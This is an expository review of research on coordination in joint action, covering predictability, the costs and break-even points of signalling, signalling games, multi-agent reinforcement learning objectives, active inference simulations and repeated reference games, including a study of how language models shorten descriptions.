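The participant repeated the same sequence several times. In the first experiment, the partner's sequence was different each time, so the participant couldn't learn what pulls to expect. In the second, the partner's sequence also stayed the same. In the third, the strength of each pull was the same on every repetition, but its direction changed.

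| What participants could predict | Landing error with a variable partner | Landing error with a steadier partner | Gap in landing times with a variable partner | Gap in landing times with a steadier partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strength nor direction | 1.03 cm | 0.86 cm | 100 ms | 92 ms |
| Both | 0.85 cm | 0.88 cm | 107 ms | 101 ms |
| Strength only | 0.88 cm | 0.84 cm | 102 ms | 97 ms |

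Across the three experiments, participants with a variable partner were clearly less accurate only when they couldn't predict the pulls, so variation wasn't always harmful. When the whole sequence repeated, they were slightly more accurate on strong pulls than on weak ones, the reverse of the first experiment. Sabu and colleagues think that meeting a familiar range of forces helped the participants prepare for each one.

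Even with a fully predictable sequence, participants' landings were less well synchronised with the variable partner's. The difference was only 6 ms but statistically significant. Sabu and colleagues speculate that partial predictability helped participants in the third experiment synchronise better. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference there was still 5 ms and synchrony did not improve with repetition. A regular order seems to remove most of the harm a variable partner does to accuracy, but perhaps not all of the harm to timing.

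### Freedom to adapt and explore

An actor who does the same thing every time can't discover a better way to do it. Sabu and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2014), who found that people whose movements varied more early in practice, in ways that mattered to the task, went on to learn faster. The variation probably let them try more ways of moving. Someone who becomes steady early for a partner's sake may therefore settle on a mediocre technique.

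How much an actor loses by being steady depends on what kind of variation they give up. Sabu and colleagues cite other studies which found that random variation doesn't help, and that a lot of variation can make people worse at retaining what they have learned. In the elastic-band experiments, participants became steadier with practice but kept varying more in the direction that the band restrained less, which may mean they were exploring where they could. Sabu and colleagues didn't test them again later or on a new task, so the experiments don't show whether having to be steady for a partner slows learning in the long run.

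Being steady also makes an agent less able to respond to surprises. If one of the people carrying the table stumbles, a partner who keeps walking at the usual pace is predictable but not helpful. *Cue properties change timing strategies in group movement synchronisation* describes a milder version of this trade-off. People who keep in time with someone else reduce the variation in the gap between them, but the constant adjustment this requires makes their own timing less regular.

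Adjusting to a partner can be better than being steady, but it is possible only when the partner's timing is visible or audible. Suppose two people each vary by 30 ms, as at the start of the earlier example, but tend to be early or late together, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of 27 ms, slightly less than the 28 ms for two independent people who have each steadied themselves to 20 ms. The first pair can also still slow down when something goes wrong.

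It may also be enough for some members of a group to stay steady while another adapts. Vesper and colleagues mention a game in which players' guesses must add up to a target number, and consistent guesses can help the group. Suppose three players learn that they are 15 short. If each of them adds 15, they overshoot by 30. If two repeat their guesses and the third adds 15, they hit the target, but if all three keep repeating their guesses, they stay 15 short.

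### Training agents to be predictable

In reinforcement learning, programs called agents learn by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. When several agents learn together, they face a version of the number-guessing problem, because each is trying to adapt to teammates that are also changing. In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019) introduced TeamReg, a method that rewards each agent for predicting its teammates' actions and for being predictable to them.

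For two agents, $i$ and $j$, a simple objective of this kind is

$$J_i = R_i - \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[(a_j - \hat a_j)^2\right] - \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i - \hat a_i)^2\right]$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s expected reward from the task, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two agents' actions, and $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$ are each teammate's predictions of them. The first penalty makes agent $i$ a better reader of its teammate. The second makes it easier to read. With $\lambda_2$ at zero, the agent still learns to predict its teammate but has no direct incentive to be predictable itself, so researchers can compare the two settings to find out whether being predictable adds anything.

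The second penalty also discourages flexibility. Suppose an agent can either always take the left-hand route and earn 10 points, or check a private sensor and take whichever route is clear, earning 11 on average. Call left 0 and right 1. If each route is clear half the time, a teammate without the sensor does best to predict 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. With $\lambda_2$ at 2, the agent loses half a point in penalties by using the sensor, but still comes out ahead. With $\lambda_2$ at 6, it would lose one and a half points, so it learns to ignore the sensor and always go left. That could be the right decision if the teammate needs to know which way the agent will go. If the teammate doesn't, the team loses an average of one point each time and gains nothing from the agent being predictable.

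Roy (2024) includes this work as a chapter of *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The chapter tests the added objectives in four small coordination tasks and a football simulator, and Roy says they led to high-performing behaviour in cooperative environments. The objectives would be riskier in competition, where an opponent could use the same forecasts. Glover and Dixon's first players became much less predictable once they were told to hinder their partner.

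Roy, Barde and colleagues also tried a second method, CoachReg, which encourages agents to switch behaviours at the same time. During training, a separate "coach" network learns alongside the agents and helps align their choices, but after training each agent chooses from its own observations. These agents resemble the pair whose timing errors rise and fall together more than the pair who each hold still. Agents that switch together can stay fairly predictable to each other without doing the same thing every time.

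## What clarity costs and when a single signal pays

In the model of the volleyball pass, the signalling cost was a divergence from habit measured in nats, which have no obvious conversion to volleyball points. To decide whether a single signal is worthwhile, an actor has to put the cost and the benefit on the same scale. The decision also depends on whether the cost falls on the actor alone or on both partners.

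### What the actor pays and what the pair pays

When two people move something together, they can inform each other by pulling harder than the task requires. In *Let the Force Be With Us* (2011), participants swung a pole back and forth between two targets by pulling on cords attached to either side of its base. They worked either alone, with a cord in each hand, or in pairs, with one cord each. Pairs pulled against each other much more than individuals pulled against themselves, especially when the task needed more coordination. These opposing pulls do little to move the pole, but they let each person feel what the other is doing. They take extra effort from both people, and they seem to have let pairs perform as well as individuals.

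One person can also make most of the effort. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, Takagi, Usai and colleagues (2018) joined people's wrists with a virtual elastic band while both tracked a target. With a stiffer band, the less accurate partner tracked better, but the skilled partner had to use more muscular effort. The skilled partner wasn't necessarily signalling, since the band passed on their movements whether or not they meant it to.

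Both agents usually lose the extra time a signal takes, because the partner has to wait for the actor to finish. In *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024) had 65 people press a start key and then one of four target keys, first for themselves and then to tell a partner in the next room which key to press. The partner, who didn't really exist, could supposedly hear the keys but not see the movement. When informing the partner, people took longer to reach the target key, held it down for longer and raised their finger higher. Everybody did the solo version first, so practice would probably have made the signalling version quicker.

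The extra height is odd, because it takes effort but a partner who can only hear the keys learns nothing from it. People may lift their hands higher out of habit when they communicate, or the height may be a side effect of moving more slowly.

A longer path takes the actor more time and leaves more room for mistakes. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) had pairs drag a picture of a ball across a touchscreen. One person moved it to either of two gaps in a wall, and the other moved it on from there. When the first person chose the gap that made the combined path longer, the pair averaged 10.7 seconds instead of 7.55 and hit the on-screen walls 0.33 times per trial instead of 0.16. These detours weren't signals, and some may have been careless choices by people who would have done badly on that trial anyway. Still, they suggest that the extra distance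 is only part of the burden of a detour. Only the first person has to put effort into the first stretch, but delays and mistakes set back both partners.

Whoever models a partner has to do the computation, and this cost is the hardest to measure. *Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) shows what the computation might involve. In its model, each player predicts the partner's next move, observes roughly what the partner does, and combines the two into a new prediction. A player who expects the partner's hand at 10 cm, sees it at about 14 cm and trusts both equally will settle on an estimate of 12 cm. The player also has to track how erratic the partner is and choose an action that works well across everything the partner might do. The paper doesn't measure how demanding this is, but an actor who is busy balancing a table may have little attention left for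 it.

Some drawbacks of clarity depend on the situation. For example, an actor may lose flexibility by behaving predictably, or a rival may gain an advantage by reading the signal.

### The break-even point

Suppose a leader can take a direct route to a room or a clear route that is two moves longer. Each move costs 1, and ending up in the same room is worth 10 to the pair. Without a signal, the follower guesses the right room with probability $p$. If the clear route removes all doubt, it raises the chance of success from $p$ to 1, so it pays when

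$$(1-p)\times 10 > 2$$

which means when $p$ is below 0.8. With two equally likely rooms, $p$ is 0.5, and the signal turns an expected 5 into 10 minus 2, or 8. A follower who would guess right nine times out of ten already gives the pair an expected 9, so the clear route would lose them a point. This is the sum for one interaction, and a signal that loses a point today may still pay if the follower remembers what it meant.

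More generally, a signal that costs $c$ and raises the chance of success from $p$ to $q$ is worth sending when $(q-p)B > c$, where $B$ is what the pair gains from success plus any damage a wrong guess would do. If a wrong guess also does 10 points of damage to the door frame, the clear route is worth taking for any $p$ below 0.9.

The leader should also compare the clear route with the best alternative, which may be to take the direct route while the follower waits instead of guessing. A follower who can wait one move to see where the leader is heading may get the same information for 1 point instead of 2.

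The value of $p$ depends on where the leader is going as well as on how uncertain the follower is. Suppose the follower thinks the study is four times as likely as the dining room, and always heads for the more likely room. A leader going to the study doesn't need to signal, but one going to the dining room will certainly lose the follower without a signal. If both know that the leader takes the clear route only to the dining room, the follower can infer from the direct route that the leader is going to the study. The leader then needs the clear route on only one trip in five, at an average cost of 0.4 points per trip.

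### Signals that are only partly understood

If the follower notices the signal with probability $r$ and otherwise guesses as before, the expected benefit falls to $r(1-p)\times 10$. A signal noticed half the time is therefore worth sending only when $p$ is below 0.6, and a signal noticed a fifth of the time or less is never worth sending, however uncertain the follower is.

A misread signal does more harm than a missed one. If the follower understands the signal 80% of the time and misses it the other 20%, signalling is worthwhile when $p$ is below 0.75. If half of those misses are instead misreadings that send the follower to the wrong room, the limit falls to 0.67. A misleading signal does more harm to a follower who would probably have guessed right without it.

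A signal can improve the follower's beliefs without changing what the follower does. In the earlier example of the two doors, a push to the left was three times as likely if the table was going left as if it was going right. If the follower starts by giving the left door only a 20% chance, one push raises that to 43%. The follower still goes right, so for this trip the leader has wasted the effort. A second push raises it to 69%, and the follower goes left. A leader who can make only one push might do better not to signal.

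### An actor who counts only its own share

So far we have assumed that the leader values the pair's total gain. Suppose instead that the leader cares only about their own points, success is worth 5 to each agent, and the leader alone makes the two extra moves. The signal is then worthwhile for the leader when $(1-p)\times 5 > 2$, which means $p < 0.6$. If $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.8, the pair would gain from the signal but the leader wouldn't.

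| Chance that the follower understands the signal | Highest $p$ at which it pays, counting the pair's benefit | Highest $p$ at which it pays, counting half the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.33 | Never pays |

The gap closes if the follower bears half the cost too. When two people carry a table along the clear route, each walks two extra moves, for a total of 4. The signal is then worthwhile for the pair only when $p$ is below 0.6. The same limit applies to a leader who walks 2 extra moves and counts only its own benefit of 5. An actor whose share of the cost matches its share of the benefit will signal exactly when signalling is worthwhile for the pair, even if it cares nothing for its partner.

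### Whose effort people try to save

Török and colleagues designed their ball-dragging task to find out which of these calculations people's behaviour resembles. Each of 12 pairs of strangers shared a touchscreen that lay flat between them. Barriers on the screen meant that the first person had to drag the ball farther to reach one gap than the other, but choosing the farther gap could shorten the second person's drag. A first person who wanted to save their own effort would always choose the nearer gap, and one who wanted only to spare the partner would always choose the farther one. Twenty-four other people did both halves of the task alone.

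| Shorter total path | First person in a pair chose the farther gap | Person working alone chose the farther gap |
|---|---|---|
| Through the nearer gap | 15% | 12% |
| Through the farther gap | 97% | 80% |
| Equal through both | 79% | 33% |

Török and colleagues conclude that participants mostly minimised the pair's combined path. Participants took on extra distance when that shortened the total, and usually left it to their partner when that was shorter overall. They didn't seem to expect a favour in return, since the results were similar in another experiment where the same person always made the choice.

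People could produce these results without adding up two people's effort, by planning the whole path as if alone and then doing the first half. Török, Stanciu and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Joint Action Costs*, ruled this out with a task in which 60 pairs collected matching shapes from separate halves of the screen. The first person chose a circle or a square, and the partner had to fetch the same shape. The first person chose the shape with the shorter combined distance 77% of the time, while the researchers put chance at 66%. Each extra centimetre cut the odds of choosing a shape by about 31% if the chooser had to cover it and by about 25% if the partner did, but the difference between these two effects was not statistically clear. Whether the work was split evenly had little effect on the choice.

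If people weighed benefits the same way, a partner's point would count for about four-fifths of their own. The leader in the route example would then signal whenever $p$ was below 0.78, just under the pair's limit of 0.8.

However, people may have had a more selfish motive. Azaad and Sebanz (2025) point out in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* that shorter paths save time as well as effort. In the earlier studies, nobody could start the next trial until both people had finished, so someone who only wanted to finish the experiment quickly would also have chosen the shortest combined path. That would explain why people gave the two distances similar weight, since waiting for a partner takes as long as doing the work.

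Azaad and Sebanz separated time from effort by letting people drag objects at the same time. In each trial, one person chose between a shared goal, to which both partners would drag an object, and a solo goal, to which only one would. Working together doubled the dragging but not the time. In the first experiment, with 20 people, the choosers favoured the shared goal more when it was nearer, even if it meant more dragging in total. In the second, with 24 people, whether the chooser or the partner would do the solo dragging made no significant difference. People were therefore neither simply avoiding work nor minimising the pair's effort. They also liked acting together, and in the first experiment chose the shared goal at least 59% of the time in every condition.

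People's choices in the equal-path trials are harder to explain as an attempt to save time. The total distance was the same through either gap, but people in pairs took the longer stretch themselves 79% of the time. People working alone usually went to the nearer gap first. This looks like real consideration for the partner, although eight of the 24 participants thought the experiment was about helping, which may have encouraged them to help. The evidence as a whole suggests that people will take a longer path for a partner when it doesn't increase the pair's total distance, but it is weaker evidence that they add up both people's effort.

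### A hidden target and a costly signal

None of these tasks required anyone to inform a partner. In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) tested directly whether people signal less when signalling costs more or when the partner has less to learn. Their earlier account of the work, *Sensorimotor interactions as signaling games* (2014), describes how they turned Spence's model of hiring into a movement task.

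Two people sat side by side, unable to see each other's faces, and moved a single cursor, the sender in one dimension and the receiver in the other. The sender knew how far away a hidden target was, and the receiver had to reach that distance without knowing it. They could communicate only through the cursor. The receiver's score depended on how close the reach came to the target, which both learned after each trial. The sender earned more the farther the receiver reached, wherever the target was, and lost points for moving the cursor in the sender's own dimension. A colour map showed the sender what each combination would earn.

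The sender was therefore in the position of Spence's job applicant, with reasons to make the target seem far away and to signal as little as possible. Leibfried and colleagues looked for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a *separating equilibrium*, the sender moves differently for different targets, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a *pooling equilibrium*, the sender moves the same way for every target, and the receiver aims for the distance that works best on average.

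In a version with two targets, the target is equally likely to be 2 or 6 units away, and the sender earns 1 point for each unit the receiver reaches. As in Spence's model, signalling costs more for the sender who has more reason to bluff, so each unit of movement costs 1 point when the target is near and half a point when it is far. A sender with a near target could gain 4 points by passing it off as far, so the movement that means "far" must be at least 4 units long for a bluff to cost as much as it gains. The same movement costs a sender with a far target only 2 points.

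If each unit of movement loses the sender twice as many points, 2 units are enough to deter bluffing. If the targets are instead 3 and 5 units away, a bluff can gain only 2 points, so 2 units are again enough. Signals are therefore smaller when movement loses more points or there is less uncertainty. Pooling, where the sender makes the same movement for every target, is also stable. The receiver can do no better than aim for the middle, and the sender gains nothing by spending points on a signal that the receiver ignores.

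In the real task, targets, signals and reaches varied continuously, and people's movements were noisy. Leibfried and colleagues estimated from the data how variable the signals were, then predicted how the amount of signalling would change with its cost and the spread of the targets. They observed both kinds of equilibrium. As predicted, most pairs signalled less when signals cost more and when the target's position varied less.

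This is good evidence that people adjust signals to their cost and to what the receiver doesn't know, but weaker evidence for how people signal when they share a goal, because these senders had a reason to mislead. In the two-target game, a higher cost shrinks the signal because a smaller movement is enough to deter a bluff. In the route example, where nobody wants to bluff, a higher cost reduces signalling because fewer signals are worth sending. Both explanations predict less signalling at a higher cost, so observing this doesn't show which is right.

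### Doing without the sums

The senders could look up their earnings on a colour map, but people moving furniture can't, and they may not weigh costs against benefits at all. Azaad and Sebanz found some support for this objection in a version of their task where people tapped an object once and it jumped to the goal, so a nearer goal saved neither time nor effort. The choosers were still less likely to pick the shared goal when the solo goal was nearer. Azaad and Sebanz conclude that people use distance as a rule of thumb for cost. Distance had no significant effect when people only pressed a "Go" button and never touched the objects, but the experiments were too small to establish that the two versions differed.

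A rule of thumb can produce much the same behaviour as a calculation. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, had pairs push handles forward against a resisting force that depended on how far to the side each person had moved. Nobody told them how the force worked, and each person felt only the force on their own handle. One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over 40 trials, the average position moved from 0.5 to about 0.7 on a scale where 1 was the equilibrium, in which both defect.

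A simple learning program behaved in much the same way. It used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action and updates it after each outcome, and it matched people's behaviour best when it was also penalized for straying from its usual actions. The program had no model of the other player. These weren't signalling games, but the results show how people could approach an equilibrium without working it out.

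They also show a weakness of learning by feel. Both players would have felt less resistance if both had cooperated, but each learned only from the force they felt themselves and drifted towards defecting. A leader who feels the extra effort of signalling but not the follower's relief might likewise learn to signal too little.

The same kind of learning can help a pair when both people feel the benefit. In *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans*, De Vicariis, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) connected 30 pairs of people by a virtual elastic band as they moved through a series of points. Partners could not see or hear each other. In some pairs, one person had practised a smooth circular path and the other a more laborious path with a stop at every point. The person with the simpler plan tended to lead and the other gradually gave way, although neither had been told the other's plan.

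Rules of thumb also save computation. Suppose half of a leader's followers have a $p$ of 0.5 and the other half a $p$ of 0.9. A leader who always signals by taking the clear route gains 3 points with each uncertain follower and loses 1 with each confident one, an average gain of 1. A leader who works out each follower's uncertainty and signals only to the uncertain ones gains 1.5 on average. If working that out uses up more than half a point each time, the leader does better to signal to everyone. This advantage can disappear as the share of confident followers grows, and once fewer than a quarter are uncertain, a leader who always signals does worse than one who never does.

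## Paying early and less later

In the route example, success is worth 10 and a signal costs 2. If the follower would guess right nine times out of ten without the signal, sending it gains only 1 on a single trip. But if the two work together again and the follower remembers what the signal meant, the leader won't have to repeat it every time. The total gain from the signal then depends on how long the follower's understanding lasts.

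Suppose the understanding survives from one round to the next with probability 0.8. It adds 1 point in the first round, an expected 0.8 in the second, 0.64 in the third, and so on:

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

So it lasts five rounds on average, and the pair gets back 5 points for the 2 it spent. Let $p$ be the chance of success without a signal, $B$ the value of success, $c$ the signalling cost and $s$ the chance that the understanding survives a round. A signal that removes all doubt then pays when

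$$\frac{(1-p)B}{1-s} > c$$

In this example, the signal is worth sending only if $s$ is above 0.5. The pair also needs at least three rounds left, counting the current one, because two rounds return only 1.8 points and three return 2.44. A leader who is going to signal should therefore do it early. A chance that the partnership will end has the same effect as forgetting. If the pair has a one-in-ten chance of parting after each round, $s$ is effectively 0.72 and the return falls to 3.6.

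The return is also smaller if the follower would have learned anyway. Suppose that after each round, a follower who lacks the understanding has a probability $h$ of working it out from how the round ended. A follower who has forgotten the signal can relearn in the same way. The signal's advantage then shrinks by a factor of $s-h$ each round instead of $s$, and its total return is

$$\frac{(1-p)B}{1-s+h}$$

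If $h$ is 0.3, the return in the example drops from 5 to 2, which only just covers the cost. If $h$ is 0.5, the return is 1.4, so the leader should let the follower find out from experience.

### A short route and a clear one

In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulated pairs of agents that repeatedly face this kind of decision. They based the agents on active inference, a theory that the brain makes predictions using a learned model of the world, which guides both perception and planning.

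The agents move through a maze of 21 squares, which consists of a square ring and two corridors that cross in the middle. One agent starts at the middle of the top edge and the other at the middle of the bottom edge. A red button is one square to the left of the centre, and a blue button is one square to the right. The agents win if they end up at the same button.

The direct route to either button takes three moves, two along the corridor to the centre and one to the side. The other route goes round the edge and takes five. An agent on the direct route doesn't reveal its destination until the last move, but one that sets off round the left-hand edge is probably going to the red button, because no agent going to the blue button would take that route.

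Each agent judges where the other is going from how close it is to each button. Maisto and colleagues score the evidence for red as the distance to the blue button divided by the sum of the distances to both. If the squares are evenly spaced, an agent that starts at the bottom and heads for red produces these scores:

| After move | Direct route | Route round the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
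| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 (at the button) | 0.69 |
| 4 | | 0.75 |
| 5 | | 1.00 (at the button) |

The second move is especially important because a follower on the direct route has by then reached the centre and must turn left or right unless it waits. A leader on the direct route has told it nothing so far, while a leader on the edge route has given it weak evidence for red.

The model also multiplies these scores by a factor that falls as the observing agent becomes more certain, so an agent with a firm belief gives less weight to what it sees. The factor is 1 for an agent split evenly between two possibilities, 0.8 for one that is 70% sure and 0.5 for one that is certain.

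### Beliefs about what both agents will do

Each agent has beliefs about four possibilities: both will press red, both will press blue, or they will press different buttons in one of two ways. A follower who knows only that the colours must match gives "both red" and "both blue" a probability of 0.5 each. A leader who knows that the goal is red is also unsure at first, but between "both red" and "red for me, blue for my partner".

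After every move, each agent updates these beliefs and scores its possible plans. A plan covers both agents' movements, although an agent can carry out only its own part. The score is the *expected free energy*, which the journal version of the paper defines for a plan $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \Big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o_\tau \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o_\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H[P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)]\big] \Big)$$

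where $\tau$ runs over the moves still to come, $o$ stands for what the agent will observe and $s$ for the state of the maze and the joint goal. Lower scores are better. The first term is the task term. It measures how far the observations that the agent predicts, $Q$, are from those it would like, $P$, such as a win. Maisto and colleagues say that it favours the shortest route. The second is the information term. It is the entropy that the agent expects in its observations, and it is high when a plan leads to places where what the agent sees would be ambiguous.

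The agent then picks a plan at random, with better plans more likely. If it has no habitual preference between two plans and the setting that controls its confidence is 1, it picks the one that scores one unit better 73% of the time. The formula has no separate penalty for each move, so the amount of information that would justify two extra moves depends on how the modellers set the agents' preferences and is not an estimate of anyone's actual effort.

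The information term makes the leader signal only because the leader's belief is about the pair's joint goal. In most active inference models, an agent gathers information to reduce its own uncertainty. The leader already knows that red is correct, so if its belief were only about the correct colour, the entropy would be zero and the leader would gain nothing from the longer route. But the leader doesn't know what the follower will do, so its belief about the joint goal has an entropy of 1 bit. It can reduce this entropy by taking a route that makes the follower likely to choose red. At the start of the leader-follower simulation, the leader's best-scoring plan was to go round the edge while the follower took the direct route to red.

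Maisto and colleagues emphasise that this gives the leader a reason to signal without the extra rule or reward that the volleyball model needed. They still had to decide what the leader would have beliefs about, and the signalling depends largely on that decision.

The leader's uncertainty about the joint goal is also an imperfect stand-in for the follower's uncertainty. Suppose the follower is convinced that the goal is blue, and the leader is 95% sure that the follower will go there. The entropy of the leader's belief is then only 0.29 bits, although the follower badly needs correcting. The leader might still signal, because the task term would show that the pair was about to lose, but the information term would give the leader less reason to signal than if the follower were undecided.

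### How the leader's routes change

In the leader-follower simulation, the agents carry their beliefs from one trial to the next. Maisto and colleagues weaken these beliefs between trials, so that neither "both red" nor "both blue" can start a trial with a probability above 0.7, to represent the possibility that the goal has changed. A follower that ends one trial certain of red therefore begins the next with some doubt, but it will still go to red if it acts on its best guess.

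Maisto and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times. On average, the leader was very likely to take the edge route during about the first five trials. It then became less likely to do so, and from about the tenth trial the direct route was its most likely choice. Over the same period, the pairs succeeded more often and their beliefs moved closer together. In one 30-trial run that the paper shows in detail, the pair failed on the first two trials and succeeded on all the others. The follower took the direct route almost every time because it had no private knowledge to convey.

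When Maisto and colleagues removed the information term, the leader took the edge route significantly less often. The agents' beliefs took longer to align, and their success rate rose more slowly. It still rose, because the follower could learn from wins and losses and from the leader's final move.

A simulation with no leader suggests how much the agents could learn from outcomes alone. Both agents started out considering "both red" and "both blue" equally likely, and either outcome counted as a win. Over 100 runs, their success rate rose from 50% to above 90% within a few trials. Maisto and colleagues then stopped the agents from inferring anything about the goal from each other's positions, while still telling them whether they had won. Performance fell drastically, and the agents kept switching between red and blue. So in this model, $h$ seems to be low and most of the benefit seems to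 come from watching the partner. Maisto and colleagues concede that giving wins and losses more weight would probably have improved the agents' success.

The leaderless pairs also show why matching beliefs aren't enough for shared understanding. At the start, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two agents' beliefs was small because both were equally ignorant. It grew as they began to favour different goals, and fell again once they settled on one.

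The leader behaves as an investor would, but it plans only to the end of the current trial and never considers what a signal will be worth in later ones. It signals early because the follower is uncertain then, and stops when that uncertainty has fallen. Planning this way makes little difference with a very uncertain follower, because the signal recovers its cost in the same trial. With the follower who guesses right nine times out of ten, it could make the leader stop too soon. A leader that counted only the current round would weigh a gain of 1 point against a cost of 2, and would miss the other 4 points gained in later rounds.

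### Towers and bottles

Maisto and colleagues say their maze closely mimics the setting of a human experiment, the "Tower Game", which Pezzulo and Dindo (2011) describe in *What should I do next?* A person and a computer built a tower of coloured blocks together, but only the person knew the pattern, such as alternating red and blue. The computer had to infer the pattern from the blocks the person placed, then choose blocks that would fit.

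People took the computer's uncertainty into account when they signalled. Pezzulo and Vesper write that people in the experiment signalled only when it would give their partner new information. Maisto and colleagues report that people were likely to make the efficient choice only when they believed their partner had very little uncertainty left. The simulated leader behaved in much the same way.

A block that reveals the pattern of the tower helps a partner predict every later block, whereas a push that shows which way a table is going is useful for only one trip. The builder can therefore justify giving up more to place the block. Pezzulo and Vesper similarly say that signalling can influence a partner's plans as well as the partner's current action.

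The resemblance between people and the simulation only modestly supports the model. Pezzulo worked on both studies, and Maisto and colleagues knew the human result when they built their agents. Many other rules would also make a leader signal less to a better-informed partner, including simply comparing the cost and benefit of signalling in one interaction.

In *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions* (2015), Candidi, Curioni and colleagues studied repetition with two human partners, using the task in which a leader and a follower try to grasp their bottles at the same moment. Pezzulo and Vesper describe a design of 552 trials in eight blocks, or 184 groups of three. The leader's movements within each group followed a rule, such as up-down-up, down-up-down, up-up-up or down-down-down.

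In all four of these sequences, the third movement repeats the first. A follower who had noticed this could predict the third movement, but would still face 1 bit of uncertainty on each of the first two if up and down were equally likely. A leader who wanted to save effort could therefore stop signalling on the third movement, but only after the follower had learned the rule. The leader would have to keep signalling on the first two, because practice would not help the follower predict them.

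Candidi and colleagues compared several models of what determined how much the leader signalled on each trial. Some used the pair's timing error, which is the time between one person grasping their bottle and the other grasping theirs. These models took the error from the previous trial, from several previous trials, from the average over the experiment, or from only the third trial of each group. Another model used the partner's current movement, and a null model included none of these influences. They scored each model on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for complexity.

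Leaders adjusted their signalling based on past interactions, while followers' tendency to imitate depended more on how the leader was moving at that moment. Leaders' signalling strategies also improved the pair's later performance. Pezzulo and Vesper report that good strategies predicted how well a pair did, especially the strategy based on timing errors in the third trials.

This makes sense if the leader is trying to find out what the follower has learned. A large error on the first or second movement may only mean that the follower had to wait for information, but one on the third suggests that the follower hasn't yet grasped the rule. But pairs that worked well together may have found it easier to use this information, so the link with performance doesn't prove that the strategy improved performance.

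Candidi and colleagues studied how people manage the effort of signalling over repeated interactions, and found that leaders adjust their signalling. Maisto and colleagues cite the experiment as part of their evidence that leaders signal less as followers become more certain. But the comparison of models identifies which past errors predict a leader's signalling. It doesn't measure how much effort the leader saved, or whether the saving made up for the earlier effort.

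### Names that get shorter

The same pattern is easier to see in conversation. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, borrow an example from Hawkins and colleagues about a home-care patient. At first the patient asks the nurse for the back pain medicine in a small blue bottle, but a week later just asks for "back meds".

Psychologists study this with *repeated reference games*. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) used the version that is now standard. A speaker and a listener see the same set of pictures in different orders, so they can't identify a picture by its position. The speaker describes one picture at a time for the listener to pick out, and they go through the whole set several times. Over the rounds, people give shorter descriptions and settle on a few of the words they used earlier.

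A long first description is a signalling cost, but it can save words in later rounds. Suppose a speaker needs 12 words to identify a picture for a new listener, but only two once they have agreed on a name. Referring to the picture six times then takes 22 words instead of 72. A speaker who began with the two-word name would save even more words, but the listener might have to guess which picture it meant.

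As the pair settles on a name for the picture, the speaker's behaviour also shifts from legible to predictable. The first description has to distinguish the picture from the others. After that, the listener mainly needs the speaker to reuse the same words. A new description might be just as accurate and even shorter, but the listener would have to work out whether it referred to the same picture.

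People can also start to build a code out of movements. In the study where participants pressed keys to inform a partner who didn't exist, Zhang and colleagues found that people held the more distant keys down for longer. A partner might guess what this meant without any practice. When the keys were equally far away but in different directions, people still varied how long they pressed, from shortest to longest in the order top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. A real partner would probably have needed several rounds to learn that code, and without one, senders couldn't find out whether it had worked.

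Hua and Artzi tested whether language models shorten their descriptions without being told to. They used records of 54 games between people that Hawkins and colleagues (2020) had collected. In each game, the speaker described each of four similar pictures six times, and the listener learned after each choice which picture was correct. Hua and Artzi had five models that can process both pictures and text play the speaker: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5. Each model could see the whole history of its game.

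They measured how settled the wording was by counting the words a speaker had added or substituted since last describing the same picture, relative to the length of the message. They ignored deletions, because people usually drop words as a name settles. Shortening "small blue bottle" to "blue bottle" therefore counts as no new words, while changing it to "blue flask" counts as one.

| Instructions to the speaker | Length of descriptions | Wording |
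|---|---|---|
| The rules of the game only | Longer over time for GPT-4, Gemini and Claude; constant for IDEFICS and LLaVA | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude kept introducing new words; IDEFICS and LLaVA repeated old messages |
| Give enough information but no more, and consider how the need for it changes | Shorter over time for GPT-4 and Claude, though GPT-4 shortened much less than people | GPT-4 and Claude still introduced many new words |
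| Make the messages shorter and shorter | Shorter over time for GPT-4, Gemini and Claude; no effect on IDEFICS and LLaVA | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude still introduced many new words |
| Also reuse earlier words, and keep the final short message | Shorter over time for GPT-4, Gemini and Claude | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude settled on stable wording, as people do |

None of the models shortened its descriptions without being told to. With the third set of instructions, the speakers used fewer words but kept changing them, which saved them some effort but gave the listeners more to do. The last set produced humanlike behaviour, but only by spelling out what people do in this particular game.

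The models did better as listeners. GPT-4 became more accurate over the course of a game, at about the same pace as people, while the other models improved less or only in simplified versions of the game. A model could therefore follow a partner's increasingly brief language without becoming briefer itself. Perhaps these models had learned to give a good answer to the current message, with no penalty for extra words. Hua and Artzi's results show that the models' training hadn't produced the human habit of becoming briefer, but don't identify which part of the training was responsible.

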